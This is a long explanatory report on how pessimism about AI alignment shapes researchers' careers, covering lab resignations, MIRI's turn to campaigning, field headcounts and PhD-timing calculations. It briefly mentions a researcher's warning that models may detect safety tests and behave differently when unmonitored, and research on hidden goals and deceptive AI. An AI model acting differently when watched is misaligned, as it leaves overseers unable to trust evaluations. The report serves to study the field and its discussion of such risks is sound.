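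Benton said his complaint was "not about one particular company". He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. He had already left when Jacob Coxon resigned, and Coxon's post persuaded him to explain his decision sooner than he had planned.

Benton was confident that people could build machinery to control the speed of AI progress, but he did not predict whether researchers would learn to align systems smarter than people, and he warned that humanity might not survive the arrival of such systems. He thought political will was missing, and so was legal protection, because companies that agreed to hold back together could break antitrust law.

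His choice of job follows from that diagnosis. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving, report dangerous incidents, meet minimum safety standards and let outsiders check that they had done so. METR could help with the outside checks. Joining another alignment team would have made more sense if he had thought the main obstacle was a missing scientific idea.

Coxon's resignation that September drew far more attention than any of these, but he had worked on pretraining, not alignment. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, describes Coxon's fears as centring on alignment, so it is easy to mistake him for a departing alignment researcher.

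Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of a particular failure either. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that pressure would make people skip steps. He left after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Giving up the shares is some evidence that he was sincere, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

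A pretraining researcher who decides that AI is likely to kill everyone has a reason to stop making it more capable, but an alignment researcher who reaches the same conclusion may decide that their work is needed more than ever. We can therefore learn little from Coxon's departure about how pessimism affects the people the alignment field is trying to keep.

### How close do they come to technical despair?

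Adler comes closest to giving alignment pessimism as a reason. He said that "no lab has a solution to AI alignment today" and that a faster race made it less likely anyone would find one in time. But he attributed the poor odds to speed, so on his account researchers would have a better chance if companies slowed down.

Robinson also argued, according to 华尔街见闻, that a good score on today's safety tests does not establish that a model will behave well after release, because the model may have detected that it was being tested. He wanted scientists to develop ways of ensuring that models make safe choices when nobody is monitoring them, and to do so before companies built much stronger systems. His call for more research suggests that he did not think it was bound to fail. Joshua Achiam, a former colleague who agreed with the essay's main criticism, said Robinson had not come to the subject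 with a doomer's preconceptions.

None of these six people expresses technical despair. That would mean concluding, after working on or studying the main research agendas, that all of them would fail even with more time and a careful employer. Yudkowsky came close in "Death with Dignity", but he used the post to explain how to keep working.

These accounts fit the prediction from Brehm's theory that distrust of institutions demoralises people sooner than technical setbacks do. Leike, Adler, Benton and Robinson all describe losing faith in a company or being alarmed by the AI race. But a few public accounts cannot test the theory, because people who left over technical difficulty may have kept quiet.

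### Leaving an employer or leaving the problem

On the available evidence, Leike and Benton left their employers but kept working on AI risk. Robinson wrote his essay to try to change how companies handle that risk, so he had not lost interest in it. Adler did not name his next job in his announcement. Only rmoehn and Sharma described plans that would have taken them out of AI safety, and rmoehn soon returned to help run a training programme.

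People also change employers without any complaint. In *Reflections on AISI*, a researcher leaving the UK's AI Security Institute said they were moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. The same announcement included plans for a new non-profit doing alignment research, which a list of resignations would leave out.

### Why someone might stay

Evan Hubinger still leads alignment science at Anthropic, though he puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Benton, who used to report to him, vouches for his sincerity and says he has worked on these problems for almost a decade.

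In the remarks Stanciuc quotes, Hubinger gives no reason for staying except his belief that Anthropic is trying its best. Many people at frontier companies think that if they stopped, someone less careful would take the lead. Stanciuc interprets Hubinger's exchange with Coxon as two answers to this argument. Coxon decided it was not a good enough reason to carry on, and Hubinger apparently decided it was.

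Samuel Marks, an alignment researcher who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, is in the same position. He said that researchers had no reliable way to align advanced systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". According to Nolan, Marks also said that more senior employees were more concerned. If he is right, people can be severely worried and still have long careers at a frontier company, but his impression doesn't account for worried people who left before they became senior.

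Employees can also protest without resigning. By early September, more than 1,300 had signed the July letter about pacing AI research. One signatory, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic, wrote that nobody there yet knew how to keep AI under human control, and called building it "an insane and suicidal thing to do" (Deseret News, 2026). Signing did not commit anyone to stop work, and thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter does not ask companies to slow down now.

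Staying has practical advantages for an alignment researcher. Frontier companies have the most capable models and the computing power to study them. Someone inside may influence a decision about a release before outsiders know about it. Public criticism can reduce that influence by annoying the colleagues who make the decision, so some people who stay may say less than they think.

Whether leaving helps the field depends heavily on who would take over the job. Suppose a researcher does 10 units of useful alignment work a year at a company and could do 5 elsewhere. If a newcomer to the field would do 8 units in the same job, leaving raises the total from 10 to 13. If the replacement comes from another alignment team, the work that team loses must be subtracted from the gain. If the company cannot replace the researcher, leaving cuts the total from 10 to 5. The best researchers are hard to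 replace, so they may have the strongest case for staying.

This calculation assumes that alignment work inside a company makes the world safer. Benton says many safety researchers he knows at AI companies worry that they may be taking part in enormous harm by continuing their work.

### Bengio's call to leave

Bengio favors leaving. In his October 2026 letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, he argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. If he is right, some of the 10 units in the example may be worth much less than they seem.

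He also rejected the argument that each company must win because only it will behave responsibly. Every company can believe this of itself, so the belief keeps all of them racing. In his view, company heads have talked about the danger but have not acted as though they had a choice.

Bengio conceded that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to bring about change. He said he was not judging people who stay. But he doubted their access was achieving enough, and he asked them to consider honestly whether they wanted to be part of the effort.

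Bengio has an interest in this advice, because he wants some of these people to work at LawZero, his non-profit. He wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work and that he planned to raise billions more. That money also makes his advice easier to follow. In 2020, rmoehn could not find anyone to pay him $5,000 a month, but a researcher who leaves a frontier company because of Bengio's letter might have a well-funded alignment job to go to.

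Bengio's advice also depends on his optimism about the science. A researcher who thought no technical approach would work would find little reason in the letter to choose LawZero over Anthropic. They would have more reason to join a campaign to stop AI development.

### Who writes a resignation letter?

Public accounts overrepresent some reasons for leaving because people who leave for those reasons are much more likely to publish them. Suppose 100 researchers leave alignment work: 20 over a dispute with their employer, 40 because they have lost hope in the research, and 40 because of money, health or family. If half of those who had disputes publish their reasons but only 5% of the others do, there will be 14 public accounts. Ten of those (71%) will be about disputes with employers, although such disputes caused only 20% of the departures.

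These numbers are invented, but people who despair of the problem do have reasons to stay quiet. If they think alignment is impossible, they may have nothing to ask for, whereas someone who thinks a company is reckless can ask for regulation or appeal to former colleagues. They may also not want to discourage friends who are still trying. Burnout, too, is awkward to disclose to future employers.

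Publicity also takes effort. Robinson hired a public relations firm to help him handle the attention, according to 华尔街见闻. A junior researcher whose grant has ended is unlikely to hire one or to be asked for an essay by *The Atlantic*.

Public letters may understate anger at an employer as well as despair about the technical problem, and nobody knows by how much. Gwern, an independent writer, describes exit terms at OpenAI that could silence departing employees and put their vested shares at risk. Such terms would suppress complaints about the company more than a general loss of faith in alignment.

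A researcher's public farewell may leave out the real reason for leaving. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever was leaving OpenAI in May 2024 for a project that mattered to him personally, and that he was confident the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Six months earlier, he had reportedly helped drive the attempt to remove its chief executive, so his stated confidence may reflect a change of mind or just politeness.

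Other people stop doing safety work because their employer reassigns or dismisses them, which doesn't show what they thought about the chances of solving alignment. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, and Intelligibberish reports that the company reassigned all seven members. The team's leader, Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned a few months later, according to Gizmodo. 华尔街见闻 reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged leaks in the same week that Robinson's essay appeared.

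The public record contains little about why researchers leave, even for the largest group of departures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said in August 2024 that nearly half of its staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. He suspected they shared his view that the company was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, but he told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak for all of them.

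## Did pessimism move people from technical research to governance and pause advocacy?

Pessimism about alignment helped turn MIRI, a well-known research organisation, into one that campaigns for a worldwide halt to AI development. There is much less evidence that pessimism moved large numbers of people out of technical research. Governance work has grown far faster than technical research since 2022, but technical research has grown too. Some prominent researchers who switched to governance took newly created government jobs.

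### How MIRI lost hope in its own research

MIRI has changed its strategy several times. Yudkowsky and two co-founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was wrong, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how very capable reasoners would behave. One question in this field is when an AI system that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that made it safe.

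In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a more engineering-heavy programme. It kept its research private by default, in case the results helped someone build dangerous AI. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, debating other researchers and funding its earlier programmes on a smaller scale.

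MIRI did not turn to politics as soon as it lost hope in the research. In an online exchange soon after ChatGPT came out, a MIRI staff member still argued that solving alignment was much more realistic than delaying AGI by 50 years. The staff member wrote that no political campaign in history had achieved anything nearly as difficult as such a delay.

MIRI's leaders changed their minds during 2023 and gave two reasons in their 2024 strategy update. First, they had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. Second, people outside the field listened. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. At a Senate forum that autumn, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their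 p(doom).

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) links growing pessimism about alignment with more hope, "relatively speaking", for an agreement between governments. The hope was slight, as MIRI's strategy update calls policy work very unlikely to save humanity, though it rates every other known plan as worse. MIRI's leaders had been pessimistic about their research since 2020 but changed direction only when they saw an alternative that looked better.

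One colleague at MIRI added a dissent to the update, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. This colleague wanted MIRI to work on open technical questions in safety standards, and expected to achieve more by persuading AI companies and government scientists than by appealing to the public.

### What became of the researchers

In 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team but had grown more pessimistic about its work producing significant results in time. Senior staff considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, before deciding to part ways.

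The researchers themselves had not given up. Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) describes being out of work for a little over a month and planning to continue much the same research, as people inside and outside MIRI had advised. He had not yet found a grant, so he asked readers for monthly donations. He felt somewhat burned out, but he attributed this to years of secretive work. At MIRI he had never been clear how a secret discovery would help anyone.

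Demski therefore lost his job because of his leaders' pessimism, not his own. A survey of departing researchers' own confidence in alignment would miss this kind of effect. Some observers thought the team would do better elsewhere, since it could choose its own direction and approach funders who disliked MIRI's politics.

### Had MIRI given up?

People were asking whether MIRI had cut back its technical research even before it changed strategy. In an online argument in 2023, one critic said this was a reasonable conclusion because MIRI had published little between 2017 and 2021. Staff replied that publishing less did not mean doing less research. They said that agent foundations research had never stopped and that three people still worked full-time on a surviving branch of the 2017 programme.

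The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. One participant suggested that Soares and Yudkowsky would have said in 2020 that they worked on a technical research agenda every day, but would have said in 2023 that they did not. A MIRI employee accepted that the leaders saw no agenda promising enough to prioritize, but objected to calling this surrender. The employee wrote that the leaders did not know what to do and would "jump on" a good idea if somebody had one.

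MIRI's leaders had given up on particular methods but were still committed to preventing a catastrophe. Psychologists who study goals treat withdrawing effort and giving up commitment as separate steps. The critics' description of the technical work became more accurate a year later, when the agent foundations team left.

### MIRI as a campaign

MIRI now wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In its communications strategy, MIRI says that "nothing less than this" will prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity. Soares and Yudkowsky made the same case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller in 2025. That December, MIRI (2025) launched its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million.

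MIRI's communications team had about seven full-time staff by then, including both authors. A separate Technical Governance Team studies how countries could enforce a halt, for example by monitoring the chips used to train AI. Four of its members wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes stopping dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe applications. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the team had six new papers for an ICML workshop, and the organisation had started a daily AI news service.

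MIRI's budget has also shifted from mainly technical work to mainly governance and persuasion. MIRI expected to spend $7.1 million in 2025, not far below the $7.7 million it spent in 2020, when its staff was at its largest. Its median plan for 2026 allots $3.2 million to outreach and $2.3 million to research, a category that now includes most of its governance work. It still funds a small amount of alignment research.

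### Other people who moved

Connor Leahy founded Conjecture, an alignment company, and led it until 2026. He is now US Executive Director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's profile of him, *Connor Leahy*, describes him as "now focused on policy solutions" but gives no reason for the change. ControlAI's *About Us* lists Adam Shimi as a policy researcher. Shimi had earlier run a project at Conjecture that fell short of its goals.

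Conjecture's leaders were pessimistic about alignment well before Leahy's move. In December 2022 his co-founder Gabriel Alfour told Paul Christiano that companies were in a race to the bottom, that alignment was hard in ways people are bad at dealing with, and that little time remained. Leahy kept running the company for more than three years after that. As at MIRI, the gap was long, so something other than pessimism probably determined when the work changed.

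Geoffrey Irving explains his own move more fully in *Reflections on AISI*. He left Google DeepMind in December 2023 for what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, and he recalls thinking that he was setting technical research aside to advise on policy. He gives three reasons for joining: technical safety research was progressing too slowly, AI developers and society were putting too little into coordination, and governments had a large part to play in coordination.

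Irving now calls his earlier view of the move "a bad take". He had assumed that most useful safety research had to happen inside an AI company, but he found much more room for it outside than he expected. He is leaving to start a non-profit that will do alignment research, although he thinks no single approach it might try is very likely to work. His move into government and back suggests that some apparent departures from technical research are temporary. It also shows that someone can have low confidence in every available method and still choose alignment research over policy.

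Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. He had long been more hopeful about alignment than Yudkowsky, so despair is unlikely to explain the move. Joe Benton, who moved from Anthropic to METR, worried about political will and outside scrutiny.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known academics to speak out, had built their careers on making AI more capable, so their advocacy did not take anyone away from alignment research. Bengio has since created technical jobs at LawZero.

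### Did technical research shrink?

Stephen McAleese's two counts are the best available comparison:

| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 | Average growth per year | Share of the field, 2022 | Share of the field, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | About 300 | About 600 | 26% | 75% | 55% |
| Governance and other non-technical | About 100 | About 500 | 71% | 25% | 45% |

Between 2022 and 2025, technical researchers became a smaller share of the field, but their number did not fall. If the field had grown to the same total size and kept its 2022 proportions, it would have had about 825 technical researchers in 2025, 225 more than McAleese found. That gap is not a count of people who left technical research, because many of the new governance workers are lawyers, economists or campaigners who would never have done it.

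The number who switched could be small. If one in five of the 300 technical researchers of 2022 had moved to governance by 2025, that would be a serious loss for alignment research, but those 60 people would account for only 15% of the 400 workers that governance gained.

McAleese's categories are also broad, and the boundary between them is blurred. The non-technical count includes work such as field-building. A former alignment researcher who designs ways to monitor AI chips for MIRI has moved to governance but still does technical work. The technical count includes researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.

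Headcounts also leave out people who support a slowdown without changing jobs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that company chief scientists and chief executives signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI research.

Other measures are even less complete. Only about a fifth of applicants to MATS for summer 2026 chose its policy track, but a single year at a programme known mainly for technical research can't show a trend. The change at MIRI is also weak evidence of where the field's money is going overall, because the public money committed to LawZero alone is about 25 times MIRI's planned spending for 2026.

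### What else could explain the shift?

ChatGPT is the most obvious other explanation for the move to governance and pause advocacy, but its effect is hard to separate from that of pessimism because it contributed to both the move and the pessimism. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) notes that ChatGPT reportedly gained 100 million users within two months, and that the models behind it made some MIRI staff more pessimistic. ChatGPT also shortened researchers' timelines and made politicians interested in AI. Governance would probably have grown after 2022 even if alignment researchers had stayed as hopeful as before.

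New jobs also mattered. Neither Britain nor the United States had a government institute for AI safety before 2023, so Irving and Christiano could not have joined one earlier, whatever they thought about alignment. Some people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) said the field had been wrong to neglect policy. Someone who believes this has a reason to move into policy even if technical research is going well. Other interviewees thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake.

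Campaigning may also have become more acceptable. *What just happened?* argues that the alignment community was long unwilling to criticise the companies building AGI. Its author had voted strongly against an early post on the subject by Shimi, apparently for fear of alienating OpenAI. If others felt the same, some people who already wanted to campaign may have held back until after ChatGPT. Their later move would look like new pessimism even though their opinion had not changed.

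Some people also join campaigns because the campaigns seem to work, whatever they think of alignment research. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes how its author came to favour the approach of PauseAI, a grassroots group, after watching its volunteers train, lobby and protest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that bipartisan anger at AI companies has given safety advocates a new opportunity, although research by the Seismic Foundation found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI.

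The alarm of September 2026, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes as an online panic, came too late to explain any of this. MIRI had changed course three years earlier, and McAleese had finished his second count a year before the alarm. The alarm may still bring in more campaigners.

### Is it reasonable to call technical progress hopeless?

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, criticised this kind of pessimism during a 2023 debate about pausing AI. He had noticed more people describing technical progress on alignment as hopeless, which he called "just not an epistemically reasonable position to take". He pointed out that people have often badly underestimated how fast science would advance, and gave flight, nuclear energy and feeding the world as examples.

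Ngo also worried about the community's culture. He argued that people do their best research when a problem fascinates them, and that a focus on technical alignment had helped keep the community motivated by fascination. He feared that a movement built around activism would reward displays of pessimism. Its members might start to oppose the most productive research because they imagined the problem to be arbitrarily hard, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power for not solving the "real problem". Ngo said he too would like AI development to go more slowly, and he asked advocates to consider how their campaigns affected the culture, not to stop campaigning.

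One critic replied that the story works equally well in reverse. Technical researchers might make steady progress but finish too late, while advocates build a coalition like the one that won huge sums for clean energy. Another critic saw AI development and alignment as two research programmes in a race, and argued that Ngo's examples are not reassuring because if science tends to move faster than people expect, dangerous AI may also arrive sooner. Ngo answered that nobody knows which problem is easier. A third participant thought this uncertainty favoured caution, because building dangerous AI too early could be disastrous, while solving alignment too early does no harm.

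Ngo's examples are a good argument against certainty that alignment is impossible. They are weaker against MIRI's stated position that the field will not solve the problem in time. Someone can expect rapid progress in alignment and still expect AI companies to move faster.

The main argument that a pause would help technical research, rather than replace it, is that it would give researchers more time. MIRI wrote in its strategy update that it doubts alignment work will have time to produce results unless policy provides that time. Anthropic, which employs many alignment researchers, wrote in June 2026 that the option to slow or pause development would be good because it would let alignment research keep up.

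A rough calculation shows when a researcher would help alignment by leaving to campaign. Suppose N researchers have T years before dangerous systems arrive, and m of them leave to campaign and win a delay of d years. The total amount of research is then:

research = (N − m) × (T + d)

If 100 of 600 researchers leave with five years to go, they need to win a one-year delay to make up for the work they would have done. With only two years to go, a delay of about five months is enough. Shorter timelines therefore reduce both the delay that campaigners must achieve and the time they have to achieve it. This calculation assumes that all researchers are equally productive and that those who stay keep working during the delay.

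Some critics thought MIRI had overlooked that last condition. When it parted with the agent foundations team, one reader asked why an organisation seeking a pause would not also fund research to make use of the extra time. Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should instead use the time to find ways to enhance human intelligence, and then let those smarter people work out alignment.

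Another reader predicted that MIRI would probably fail to gain much political influence but succeed in "dissuading people from doing technical research". No large effect of that kind has appeared so far, and applications to MATS have kept growing since MIRI changed its strategy. But they might have grown faster without the change, and the people most likely to take MIRI's judgement seriously are a small fraction of those applicants.

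## How does the effect change with career stage?

Some young people who expect advanced AI soon seem to hurry into AI safety work and find long degrees less attractive. Established AI researchers may be reluctant to take the danger seriously because doing so could mean doubting their life's work. These comparisons rest mostly on individual stories, because no study has measured how pessimism affects people at each career stage.

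| Stage | What a person may give up | Length of training | Evidence about pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | A degree | Up to four years | Two named students who left, a few personal accounts |
| Doctoral student | Higher pay and a quicker start | Three to seven years, with research along the way | Advice and personal accounts |
| Professional changing career | Salary and seniority | About three months for a fellowship | Personal accounts, programme figures that combine all stages |
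| Established AI researcher | Pride in past work | Little | Bengio's account, Gates's interviews |

### Two students, or a wave?

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She thought the way people were developing AGI would lead to human extinction in "a large majority of the scenarios", according to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and had no plans to return to MIT. In March 2026, she was still writing a newsletter about machine-learning safety.

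Adam Kaufman left Harvard, where he studied physics and computer science, to work at Redwood Research on preventing deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The blog post *No Fate But What We Make* describes a "rare dropout wave" at Harvard and MIT, but it names only Blair and Kaufman, which is too few to establish a wave. Of the two, only Kaufman clearly moved into technical alignment research, since Blair's job is to write about it.

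The same post claims that half of Harvard undergraduates consider AI extinction risk as urgent as pandemics or nuclear war. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, 2024) put the figure at 40% in a sample of 326 students. Harvard has about 7,000 undergraduates, so if the sample was representative, about 2,800 held this view. Even a wave of departures would probably involve a tiny fraction of the students who take the danger seriously.

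Half of the students in the survey also worried that AI would harm their job prospects. That worry gives them a reason to hurry even if they expect alignment to go well. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had helped run the university's AI safety club, argued that if AI is going to automate a person's career by the end of the decade, each year at college takes a year off that career. His argument depends on short timelines but not on alignment pessimism.

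In a forum post called *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI*, a computer-science student due to graduate in 2028 doubted both their own ability and whether they had enough time, but never said that alignment was impossible. The student wanted to help with AI safety but did not feel capable of becoming a brilliant researcher, and could not finish a doctorate before 2031. They were considering dropping out, changing subject or donating to AI safety charities.

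One person replied that almost nobody who wants a high-impact career should drop out without an excellent alternative. A degree might become more valuable, because employers will find it harder to judge applicants by test tasks that AI can do. Blair has cautioned that only very resilient people should leave college as she did. News coverage probably understates the risk, since a student who leaves and finds no job makes a less appealing story than one who joins a well-known organisation.

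Most students who hear alarming forecasts probably stay at college. In *Are we cooked?*, a Carnegie Mellon student described hearing such forecasts at a weekend workshop that AI safety groups at MIT and Harvard organised in March 2026. A speaker from Anthropic asked the audience to estimate the chance of AI killing more than a billion people under various scenarios. Many participants expected superintelligence within two to six years, and several questioned the student's plan to go into academia.

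The student concluded that humanity would be "very cooked" if superintelligence arrived that soon, and called this a big motivation for working on the problem, but also wondered whether campaigning for regulation would be better. They felt alone with their thoughts for a few days afterwards. They still planned to go to graduate school and to do more outside research in the meantime.

### Is there time for a doctorate?

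A doctorate usually takes three to seven years, so a student who starts one now may finish after the most important decisions about AI have been made. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Alex Lawsen (2023) argued that people were giving this worry too much weight. Lawsen was a career adviser at 80,000 Hours but was speaking for himself.

Lawsen started with estimates from the forecasting website Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, then six years away, and a 9% chance that it already existed under the question's definition. If that 9% is excluded, the chance that a person would still have time to help after a six-year delay was 41/91, or 45%. A doctorate would then be worthwhile if it made someone a little over twice as effective. Lawsen thought the right degree could easily make that much difference to the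 right person, but that the wrong one could do harm. He also distrusted the forecasts and advised people to assume a wider range of dates.

His calculation treats a career as a single block of work that is either done in time or not, which makes a doctorate look better than it should. If AGI comes in seven years, someone who starts work today has seven useful years, while someone who first spends six years on a doctorate has one. But Lawsen pointed out that doctoral students also do research, and gave the example of Collin Burns, who published a notable paper in only his second year.

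A slightly fuller calculation includes both points. Suppose dangerous AI arrives in T years, a doctorate takes five years, and a year of research as a student is worth half a year in a job. If the degree makes someone m times as productive afterwards, it is the better choice when:

2.5 + m × (T − 5) > T

If dangerous AI arrives in 15 years, the degree needs to make the person only 1.25 times as productive to be justified. That rises to 1.8 times if it arrives in eight years and 3.5 times if it arrives in six. If it arrives within five years, no increase in later productivity can justify the degree.

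One of Lawsen's readers thought he had understated the case for urgency. The reader argued that alignment research has steps that must happen in order, so 100 people working for one year will achieve much less than ten people working for ten, and that early work is more valuable while the field is small. The reader suggested that an extra year of work now could be worth three to ten times as much as one a decade later. Lawsen replied that people working just before AGI will know better what it looks like, and that a growing field full of juniors will need more experienced researchers to direct them.

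The chance that alignment is solvable doesn't appear in the inequality, because it would multiply both sides equally. Someone who lowers their estimate of that chance from 50% to 5% has less reason to do alignment research at all, but no new reason to prefer a job to a doctorate. Short timelines, by themselves, do favour the job. A person's p(doom) is therefore a poor guide to whether they should start a long degree.

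The effect also depends on the kind of technical pessimism. If someone thinks known methods will fail but a new idea might succeed, a doctorate could be a good place to look for one. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* mostly argues against the degree, but accepts that fundamental research can contribute to later breakthroughs even if no company uses it immediately. Someone who thinks no idea will work has little reason to look for one.

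That essay came from someone who had quit a doctorate in AI safety in Germany. They argued that most academic papers have no effect on the world. Students also lack the computing power and access to unreleased models that company researchers have, and they may wait months to find out whether a project worked. Before starting, the writer had promised to reconsider the degree later. When the time came, they were unhappy and unproductive, and no longer believed in the impact of their work. They still encouraged others to join the field by quicker routes.

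Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, thinks many people in AI safety undervalue PhDs. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, he recommends a PhD to people who want to lead research, because they need practice at open-ended exploration. He suspects that many complaints about PhDs apply to any job that provides this practice. He recommends that people who want to become strong contributors to experiments join a good team as engineers.

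Anyone unsure about doing a PhD can apply first and decide later. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, published before the deadlines for autumn 2025 entry, estimates that applying takes a few days to a few weeks, plus a fee of about $80 per university. Successful applicants then have most of a year to see how AI develops before they start. They can also leave partway through if they come to expect advanced AI sooner, though this may upset their supervisor. For people finishing a programme like MATS with no job offer, a funded doctorate is more secure than a series of short grants.

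The option to leave is less useful if AI advances suddenly. Lawsen noted that a student whose timelines shorten because AGI has just arrived will be too late to switch.

Short timelines lead some people to consider changing their plans. In *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, a master's student in Amsterdam had intended to do a doctorate, but began considering an engineering job after coming to believe that human-level AI had about a 50% chance of arriving within 15 years. That job would keep the student in technical work.

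One forum commenter described the opposite reasoning, saying that many aspiring researchers choose doctorates because they expect to have almost no impact if timelines are short. They plan instead for longer timelines, in which they think they could help. The commenter thought they were underestimating what they could do in a short time, especially through governance or public outreach. If the commenter's impression is right, people who expect short timelines hurry only when they see something useful to do quickly.

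### Leaving an established career

Professionals with relevant skills can retrain much faster than students. Someone who expects dangerous AI in three years would spend only about 8% of the remaining time on a three-month fellowship. But professionals may find it harder to give up a salary, especially if they have children or a mortgage, and they may have to start again as junior researchers.

Programmes like MATS have so few places that the chance of getting in probably matters more to applicants than the length of the training. Applying carries little risk for people who keep their jobs until they have an offer, but those who resign first may spend months without an income.

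One career changer had already resigned and hoped to find AI safety work after a study break. During a BlueDot course, they raised their p(doom) from 10% to 50%, alarmed by discussions of unemployment, hostile states and an arms race. They became more pessimistic about institutions but still planned to study the technical side. Brehm's theory of motivation would predict that losing faith in institutions makes people give up sooner, but this person may have been too newly committed, or too worried about finding a job, to reconsider.

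Programme figures can't show whether this reaction is common. The best-known retention rates from MATS and LASR Labs combine alumni who came from university with those who came from long careers elsewhere. If 90% of recent graduates stayed in the field but only 50% of career changers did, a programme with three graduates for every career changer would still report 80% retention. Figures by age and previous job would reveal the difference, but not its cause. Career changers might leave more often because they have lost hope, or because they can return to a well-paid profession. AE Studio's survey doesn't help much either, because most of its respondents were young.

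In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*, Todd considers scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and says not everyone needs to bet on the earliest date. A senior government official has much more influence today than a new graduate. So even if both expect AGI at the same time, the official should usually act now, while the graduate may gain more by building skills for a later date.

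### When the danger threatens a life's work

Bengio had been doing AI research since 1986 when he turned to AI risk. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading an early copy of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book about losing control of advanced AI. He understood the argument but did not take in what it meant for his own career. He cared about society and was already working on AI ethics, but he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and he went on trying to give AI systems better reasoning.

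When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him, and GPT-4 then showed progress in reasoning. He had spent more than two years on a method he thought might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between five and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

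Shorter timelines made an argument he already knew seem urgent. Learning that the technical problem was unsolved gave him another reason to change direction rather than discouraging him.

The change was painful for Bengio, who told TIME for its profile *Yoshua Bengio* that it was like discovering he had been building a bomb after a lifetime of thinking he was doing good. He writes in the essay that people's need to see themselves as good can lead them to look for reassuring arguments. Some days he wished he could dismiss the thoughts, but he kept thinking about his 20-month-old grandchild. He also denied feeling "lost" over his life's work, as a BBC headline had said. In his 2026 letter, Bengio writes that once the conflict became too great, he felt he had no choice but to work on the risks.

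A student who hears the same warning doesn't have decades of research to defend, so established researchers may be more likely to deny the danger or avoid the subject. Witte's model predicts this response in people who see no way to control a danger. For Bengio, though, the threat was partly to his view of himself, and he could reduce it by changing what he worked on. Researchers who believed that no useful safety work was possible would not have that option.

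His account cannot show how often senior researchers react like this. He wrote it after changing his mind, and those who still avoid the subject are unlikely to publish essays about it. Gates's interviews cover many more AI researchers, though not all of them were senior. Those who said they had other priorities may have been sincere or avoiding an uncomfortable subject, and an interviewer cannot easily tell which.

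Bengio also had practical advantages over most people who change direction. He was already famous and could redirect his own research without persuading an alignment organisation to hire him. An unknown student who reached the same conclusions would have to compete for a job.

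## Which research agendas gain or lose people when alignment looks harder?

Some researchers who lose faith in one approach to alignment stay in the field and switch to work that gives quicker results. When the problem looks harder, long-term theory therefore seems most likely to lose people, and experiments on current models seem most likely to gain them. The evidence is thin, mainly one influential argument and a few published changes of direction, because nobody has tracked how researchers move between agendas.

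Research agendas differ in how quickly they produce results. An experiment on current models, such as giving a model a hidden goal and testing whether colleagues can find it, may take only weeks. In agent foundations, the mathematical theory MIRI once concentrated on, people can work for years without knowing whether their approach is right.

### How a field could drift towards easier problems

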